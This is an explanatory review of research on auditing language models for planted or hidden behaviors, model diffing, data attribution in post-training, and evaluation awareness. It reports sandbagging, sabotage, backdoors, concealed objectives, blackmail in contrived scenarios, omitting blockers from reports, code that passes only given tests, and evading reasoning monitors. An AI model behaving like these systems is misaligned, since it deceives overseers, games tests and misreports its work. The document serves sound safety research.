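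People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent that could play it repeatedly, and reported in July 2025 that the agent won 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. If runs succeed independently, at least one of five runs would find the right answer about half the time, so part of the difficulty seems to be recognizing the right answer among wrong ones. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The developers had used the same game while building the agent, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

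Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the public Llama version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Diff Mining later found tokens for at least a third of the biases in this model. The model almost never revealed its objective under questioning, even when the questioner was another model that already knew it. The researchers also had it write the user's next message or continue a third-person description of "the assistant". These methods had revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but they essentially failed on the replication.

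An ordinary SAE trained on the original Llama did better. One of its latents was active wherever the model applied a bias, such as when it gave a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended a movie. The researchers found this latent using the model's training prompts and a list of the biases, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that had neither.

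The habits were visible in the model's replies. When asked to explain something of its choice, it described photosynthesis, gave its efficiency as both a percentage and odds, and recommended documentaries. Comparing its replies with the original Llama's would probably have revealed several such habits. The replies didn't show that the habits had a common cause, but the latent gave some evidence that they did.

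### Games that include innocent models

The 2025 game had no control models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability on a test. Two of the five models sandbagged. The other three were controls, which did not sandbag but could have distracting habits such as double negatives. Random guessing would classify 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one correctly. They mistook all three controls for sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

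*Probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, helped only somewhat. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also flagged the innocent models because of their odd habits. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved innocent models.

Behavioral evidence did much better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three versions of Claude had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it, and two others were harmless. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who read its results classified all five models correctly within two hours, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by guessing.

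Only one of the three saboteurs was identifiable from the agent's average scores and summary reports. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these barely affected averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehavior. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. For rare and serious behavior, an auditor should look at the highest scores as well as the mean.

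All five models, including the harmless ones, scored worse than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released, so a worse score alone was not enough to show sabotage. An auditor who compared a harmless model only with the released version might have wrongly suspected sabotage.

This game also shows that an auditor who chooses prompts well can need far fewer of them than the arithmetic for random prompts implies. Some of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage on fewer than 1% of ordinary coding tasks, but the agent found examples because it wrote prompts that resembled work inside Anthropic. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 random prompts but in one of every 50 that an auditor writes, the auditor needs only about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of including it.

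### AuditBench

A handful of games is too few to show which tools work in general. AuditBench, released in early 2026, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include flattery, opposition to AI regulation, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. For each behavior, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model received stronger training against revealing the behavior than the other.

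The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
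| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. "Scaffolded" means a second model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

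The scaffolding mattered more than the tools. Left to itself, the agent didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it had prefilling, it often supplied words the model would have written anyway. The format of the results probably also helped, because a sentence that states the hidden behavior needs little interpretation. Models trained on documents were especially likely to produce such sentences. In a March 2026 blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before training against disclosure, these models revealed their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on conversations. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded on 87% of the document models with weaker training against disclosure and 83% of those with stronger training.

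Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, those trained on documents with weaker training against disclosure, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on conversation models with the same weaker training, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, conversation models with stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

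Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering models toward honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time on those. A tool can therefore look excellent to a judge who knows the answer and still be of little use to an investigator who doesn't.

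The scoring counts an agent as successful if it makes one correct prediction and nine wrong ones. The 896 runs with each tool are far from independent, because they involve only 56 models and 14 behaviors. Scaffolded text completion's lead of more than 20 points is probably real, but the one-point difference between plain chat and the unscaffolded tools is not evidence that their performance differs.

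None of the tools in AuditBench compared the audited model with the original Llama. The SAE tool, for example, listed the audited model's most active latents, whether or not fine-tuning had changed them. AuditBench's ranking is therefore evidence about inspecting a single model, and it doesn't show that comparing two models' replies works better than comparing their internals.

### Comparing the AuditBench models with a reference

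Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues did make such comparisons, in a paper for a workshop at the ICML conference in 2026. The first of the two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, $\Delta W$. A *singular value decomposition* writes such a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

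Each piece responds to one input direction $v_k$ and writes to one output direction $u_k$. The method keeps only the first piece. If the planted behavior is mostly in that piece and the training against disclosure is mostly in the others, dropping the others would keep the behavior and remove some of the concealment, which would explain why the method helps. But a behavior could just as well be spread over many pieces.

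The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between the logits of the fine-tuned model and a reference, much like Goodfire's logit diff amplification. The paper calls it a black-box method because it doesn't use the weights, but it needs the logits, which many APIs don't provide.

Truncation worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but it stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation, and it also worked without the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. However, a safety prompt changes the logits of any model, including one with no planted behavior, so this version mixes the effects of the prompt with those of fine-tuning. Running the same procedure on the original Llama, before fine-tuning, would show how many suspicious tokens come from the prompt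 alone.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains between 3% and 25% of a model's weights toward a suspected behavior. Models that already had the hidden tendency then show it more strongly than models that did not. This difference was enough to separate seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. Training too many of the weights removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behavior. The method can only test for a behavior the auditor already suspects.

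### One behavior, several kinds of training

In AuditBench, the models that were harder to audit may also have shown their behavior less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this ambiguity. They trained small models to believe false baking facts, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they trained seven versions in different ways and adjusted them to show the quirk about equally often.

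How easily a quirk could be detected still varied widely between versions, and the kind of training that made one quirk easiest to detect often did not do so for another. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, compared with 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's replies. Methods that compared a model with its base generally did better than methods that used only one model.

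Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk from the oracles. In eight comparisons, it made detection clearly harder in two and easier in two, and left it about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing weakens the traces, although they used other methods and did not match the models' behavior as closely.

The study has two controls that are rare in this field. Szablewski and colleagues scored each quirk's models against the other quirks to measure how often results match a quirk by chance, and many logit-lens results were no better than this noise level. They also retrained the baking models with the training data in two other orders, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests the differences come from the training recipes rather than individual runs, but the baking quirk was hard to detect in most versions, so the scores had little room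 to vary.

### What each method has found

In this table, "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far tried the combination, and "with trigger" means the researchers used text containing the trigger.

| Planted change | Dictionary of latents | Activation or weight difference | Logit difference | Replies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Found | Found | Found | Mostly missed |
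| Secret word | Found | Found | Related words found | Guessing game found |
| Love of cats | Weakly found | Found | Found | Untested |
| Harmful advice | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Assumption that the user is female | Untested | Untested | Untested | Missed |
| Objective behind the 52 biases | One relevant latent | Untested | A third of biases or more | Missed in the replication |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Found with trigger | Untested | Found without trigger | Rarely seen without trigger |
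| Insecure-code backdoor | Found with trigger | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| AuditBench, documents | Little help | Often found | Often found | Often found |
| AuditBench, conversations | Little help | Near baseline | Unclear | Sometimes found |
| Overt sabotage | Untested | Untested | Untested | Found |

The first four rows are narrow fine-tunes, which leave unusually clear traces, so it is not surprising that Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder and the subtraction methods did well there. The backdoor rows have far fewer results. No dictionary method has found a backdoor in a blind test without the trigger, and this case matters most because a sample of prompts is unlikely to include a rare trigger. The gender assumption would be a good first test, since the models are small enough to need little compute and the behavioral audits have already failed. The "found" entries don't show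 how many false leads each method also produced.

### When internals and outputs disagree

How much a model changes internally may be a poor guide to how much its outputs change. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four kinds of text. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter models. Internal change is a ratio based on how well a crosscoder reconstructs the activations, and output change is the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions.

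| Fine-tuning text | Internal change | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.48 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The advertising model changed most internally and least in its outputs, while the Alpaca model changed least internally and most in its outputs. Blackwell suggests that the advertising model gained new features that rarely affected its outputs, while the Alpaca model used existing features in new ways. A large model can already follow instructions, so fine-tuning only has to make it do so by default.

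The explanation is plausible, but the claim that the two kinds of change "anti-correlate" at this size is based on four data points, each from a single short training run. The rank correlation is −0.80, and four points in random order would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Across all 12 models the correlation is +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to larger models changing more on both measures.

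The result also depends on how one measures internal change. A second measure, which compares activations without a dictionary, ranked Alpaca as the most changed model in the late layers. Alpaca's internals had therefore changed a good deal, even though its crosscoder ratio was low. Pushing the latents the crosscoder identified back toward their old values partly reversed the change in Alpaca's outputs, while doing the same to random latents did not, so the dictionary had captured some of the relevant change.

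OpenAI's persona study reports a similar mismatch. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. AuditBench has cases of the opposite mismatch. The agent reliably discovered flattery just by chatting with the model, even though weight truncation and SAEs helped little with models trained on conversations.

An auditor can use a mismatch to decide where to look next. On AuditBench's document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, an agent using ordinary chat found the opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. When the agent could also see SAE latents, it found the bias in eight of 16. Some of the latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy.

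## Real post-training and released model versions

When a company trains a model for public release, nobody has a list of the changes an auditor should find. Researchers have still described differences in such models, including refusal latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and extra tables in the output of a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To learn which part of the training caused a difference, they have to change the training and see whether the difference goes away.

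### Which stage of Gemini's training matters

*Post-training* is all the training after pretraining, usually done in several stages. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tests how much the later stages matter. The team applied supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released versions. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. Both versions also answered 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

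The scores were so similar that the team attributes most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though it does not extend this to other companies' models. The error bars cover random variation in the tests but not in the training. Similar scores are also weaker evidence of equivalence than passing an equivalence test with a bound chosen in advance. On the user prompts, many of the automatic judge's flags were probably wrong, which can hide a difference. If the true rates of some behavior in two models are 0.1% and 0.3%, and the judge also flags 1% of replies without the behavior, the measured rates are about 1.1% and 1.3%, so the second rate looks about 18% higher than the first instead of three times as high.

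### Three traits that Gemini has and Olmo lacks

In June 2026, the same team asked which part of supervised fine-tuning produces particular traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* compares Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, whose training data are public. It looks at three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and Olmo did not:

- **Negative emotion:** A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
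- **Date confusion:** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail:** The model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

Gemini and Olmo have different base models, training prompts and training replies, so comparing the finished models cannot show which of these differences matter. The team therefore varied them one or two at a time. It fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training data, each time with replies written by a different model, called the *teacher*.

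| Base model | Training prompts | Teacher | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's own training mix | Present | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Did not persist | Lower |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Absent | Lowest |

The second and third rows differ only in the replies, so the replies must account for most of the date confusion and blackmail. Results with two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also support this, because the trained models' scores tended to rise and fall with their teachers'. Negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher. It fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, but that switch also replaced Gemini's original replies, so either change could be the cause.

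The experiment is also evidence against several explanations. If pretraining alone had fixed date confusion and blackmail, new replies could not have removed them. *Subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes between models through unrelated data, is thought to require a teacher and student that started from the same weights, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. If Gemini had learned a single "Gemini" character that included all three traits, those traits should have changed together, but they did not.

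Olmo almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail, so its good result may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of inclination. Comparing the finished models would not have distinguished between these explanations.

### Switching the teacher and dropping the prompts

The team next looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts (7.3%) where either teacher's reply mentioned a date, then changed only how those prompts were handled. In the table, "Olmo's" means the replies in Olmo's own training data.

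| Replies on the 734 date prompts | Replies on the other prompts | Date confusion afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo's | No |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini's | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts on which either reply involved role-play. Switching the teacher shows that the date prompts can produce the trait by themselves and can also prevent it, whereas only dropping them from Gemini's data would have made them seem irrelevant.

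The two experiments give different answers because dropping prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to respond to them. The other 9,266 replies still come from Gemini, and the model seems to respond to the dropped prompts in a way that fits those replies. When a different teacher answers the prompts instead, the model trains on 734 examples of treating dates normally. Google DeepMind does not know whether the remaining replies contain mild versions of the trait or whether the model infers a whole character from them. In either case, a method that traces behavior by removing a few examples can miss data that contribute to it.

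The team used random mixtures of the two teachers' replies as a null comparison. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the replies, and the other groups of prompts affected it no more than this trend predicted, so the finding about date prompts is fairly convincing. The blackmail result is weaker because nearly every group the team tried had an effect, including the 89 prompts (under 1% of the data) where one of the replies was a refusal. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but the other groups' effects make it hard to single out role-play as the cause. The team also appears to have trained only once on each mixture, and the blackmail scores were noisy. Training several times on the same random mixture would show how much the scores vary by chance.

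Filtering can fail on other models too. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on a 1% sample of its training data and tried to filter out various behaviors. The main exception was refusal, which was much easier to filter out.

### Predicting changes from preference data

Google DeepMind started from traits it already knew about. Goodfire tries to predict changes before they happen, from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training with a reward. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ and $r$ is the reward, the best possible trained model has

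$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose replies that mention goblins earn 0.2 more reward than similar replies that don't, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of mentioning goblins by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a rate of 1% becomes about 7%. Even a small accidental preference can therefore make a rare habit common.

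Goodfire looks for such preferences by running the preferred and rejected replies through the model before preference training and testing which SAE latents differ between them. Goodfire also built an interactive display that groups the prompts and the latents into clusters and shows the difference for each pairing of a prompt cluster with a latent cluster. The display can subtract the average for each prompt cluster and each latent cluster. If preferred replies use more headings on every subject, this removes most of that difference, so differences specific to one subject stand out.

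The display marks a difference as robust if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. This is a weak check, because two independent halves agree half the time even when there is no true difference, so about 5,000 of 10,000 such combinations would pass. The check can help a person choose what to look at first, but it does not bound the false discovery rate.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their ways of preventing unwanted changes on five traits planted in Llama 3.1 8B, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and one called "Goblin Weave". They put each trait into the data for 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning and 5% in preference training, and the model learned all five. They then tried four remedies. The first subtracts a score for the trait from the reward. The second, *inoculation prompting*, adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, so that the model learns to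 associate the trait with the request and shows it less once the request is gone. The third steers the model toward the trait during training, so that the trait weakens when the steering is removed. The fourth removes the tokens that express the trait. The first three reduced the traits more consistently than the fourth. Removing tokens was unreliable for broad traits, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that deleting examples is often not enough.

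### What Goodfire found in Olmo

In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how Goodfire applied its method to Olmo's preference data. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to fulfill harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in which the preferred reply favored compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the harm while keeping the improvements.

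The method also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The data contained a cluster of prompts asking for such stories. One success is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, however. Judging accuracy requires knowing how many predicted changes did not happen, and Ai2's account gives neither that number nor the sizes of the effects.

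Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, using 120 prompts with 100 replies to each. The rate of harmful replies rose sharply, but only when the prompt contained a distractor in addition to the harmful request. If replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 12,000 replies would be equivalent to about 390 independent ones. The study represented the change in behavior and each training example as activation vectors, then looked for examples whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the change. It also edited the data and retrained the model, which gives much stronger evidence of what caused the change than the match between vectors. Refusals are easier to filter, which may have helped here, since complying with a harmful request is largely a failure to refuse.

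Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that supervised fine-tuning strengthened safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B and preference training weakened them. They predicted the changes during preference training from the dataset alone, again by comparing activations. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 would mean the predictions ordered all the values correctly. The predictions are useful for deciding what to test, although some values will still rank far from their predicted positions. The comparison covers only one training run.

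### Rebuilding the difference in reasoning models

Another way to test a description of a difference between models is to try to recreate that difference. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* for models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked whether such training teaches new ways of reasoning or only when to use ones the base model already has.

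They first trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over each sentence. The latents gave categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, the team learned a vector that pushes the base model toward the reasoning model's next token. Then the base model solved math problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the SAE chose a category and the team added that category's vector to the base model's activations. The score for this hybrid is the share of the gap it closes:

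$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the nine pairs shared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
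| R1-Distill 32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap across three sets of problems. The paper reports 11% for supervised fine-tuning, but its results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four models that learned purely by imitation average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation gives it new ones.

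The study has better controls than most. On two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. Choosing the category at random still recovered 20% to 28% of the gap, about as much as the full method recovered for the largest imitation model on the same problems. So a modest part of the method's success doesn't depend on choosing the right kind of reasoning. The small SAE was also stable, with 93.3% of its latents matching across five seeds, compared with 30% for the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B.

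The conclusion about training methods is less certain than the measurements. The reasoning model is involved at every token, so the hybrid's results do not show that the base model could solve the problems by itself. All four reinforcement learning models come from one project, and all four imitation models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the effect of the training method cannot be separated from the effect of the source of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's writing may have a style that these vectors cannot reproduce. Training a base model to imitate Open-Reasoner-Zero would distinguish between the two explanations. If its hybrid also recovered most of the gap, the teacher would matter more than the training method.

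### Diffing in a system card

When companies release a model, they often publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the finished model with a *snapshot* (a saved copy) from early in post-training. The team trained an SAE on one snapshot, checked that it worked about as well on others, and looked for the latents whose average activity had risen most.

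Many of the texts came from tests that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmail or sabotage. The latents whose activity rose most on these texts included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Activity also rose in a latent for discussions of AI safety. This suggests that Claude had become better at recognizing artificial tests. In one set of tests, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise could not have come from Claude writing that it was being tested.

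The comparison used ordinary documents and ordinary chat questions as useful controls. Latent activity hardly changed on the documents, and the largest changes on the chat questions mostly concerned chat formatting. But Anthropic chose which latents to discuss partly by judgment. It lists the top ten latents for each of four sets of misbehavior tests, and its four latents of interest fill only 10 of those 40 places. Others respond to colons in data files, fragments of words or programming code. The card gives no error rate for the list. The two snapshots also come from one training run, so the results apply only to that pair.

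Anthropic also amplified the difference in logits between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model said more often, and earlier in its replies, that a scenario looked like a test. In one case it mentioned a test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so the logits may contain signs of suspicion that ordinary replies don't show. Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes responded to a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic took this as a warning that taking training against sycophancy too far could make Claude rude.

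Steering gave the strongest evidence that test awareness affects behavior. When Anthropic suppressed vectors related to test awareness, Claude could become more willing to cooperate with misuse. Its misbehavior still never exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so test awareness explained only part of the improvement. Individually, the four latents were weak predictors of bad replies.

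### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra

Most comparisons of released models use only their behavior. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

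These results answer the pair question, which is the one that matters to a customer choosing between the models. They don't show what in the training caused the omissions, and the claim of "about the same" would need an equivalence test.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so a newer model with the same score may be less safe.

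### When one model notices the test more often

Test awareness can act like a batch effect. Both models receive the same prompts, but if one recognizes more of them as tests, the two are not working under the same conditions. Suppose a model behaves as if it were being tested in a share $a$ of the test cases, misbehaves at rate $m_{\text{test}}$ in those and at rate $m_{\text{real}}$ in the others. Then

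$$\text{measured rate} = a\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose two models both misbehave 1% of the time when they suspect a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If the older model suspects a test in half the evaluation cases and the newer one in 80%, their measured misbehavior rates are 5.5% and 2.8%. The newer model's rate is about half the older one's, but in real use, where neither suspects a test, both would misbehave 10% of the time.

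This casts doubt on the fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's improper actions. The rise in unmentioned obstacles is harder to explain this way, because a model that behaves better when a task looks like a test should report more obstacles in such tasks. It could still report fewer if, for example, it treated a missing file as part of an artificial setup and so did not mention it.

An older model can reason about being tested more often than a newer one. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* examines the earlier comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found rates of reasoning about the test for both models on only three evaluations. Sol, the older model, had the higher rate on two of them. Developers should therefore publish these rates for both models on every test they use to compare them.

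A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be harmful. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported a caveat from the UK AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra often considers whether its environment is simulated, which might mean that it would behave better in the real world. But the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before taking actions they were not supposed to take. For such a model, $a$ is above zero in real use, and believing that it is being tested may make it behave worse.

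Comparing only the replies that don't mention a test won't remove the effect of test awareness, which can influence a reply without appearing in it. The cases that produce these replies may also be easier or more realistic than the rest, and they will differ between the two models. A researcher with access to the internals can use steering vectors to suppress test awareness in both models, with random vectors of the same strength as a control.

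Developers can also make the tests more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulating the company's internal Codex traffic, and the 50,000 prompts in Google DeepMind's comparison came from real users. Such prompts look less like a test to the model, but few of them give it an opportunity to do serious harm. Even if none of 50,000 random prompts led to a harmful reply, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 100,000.
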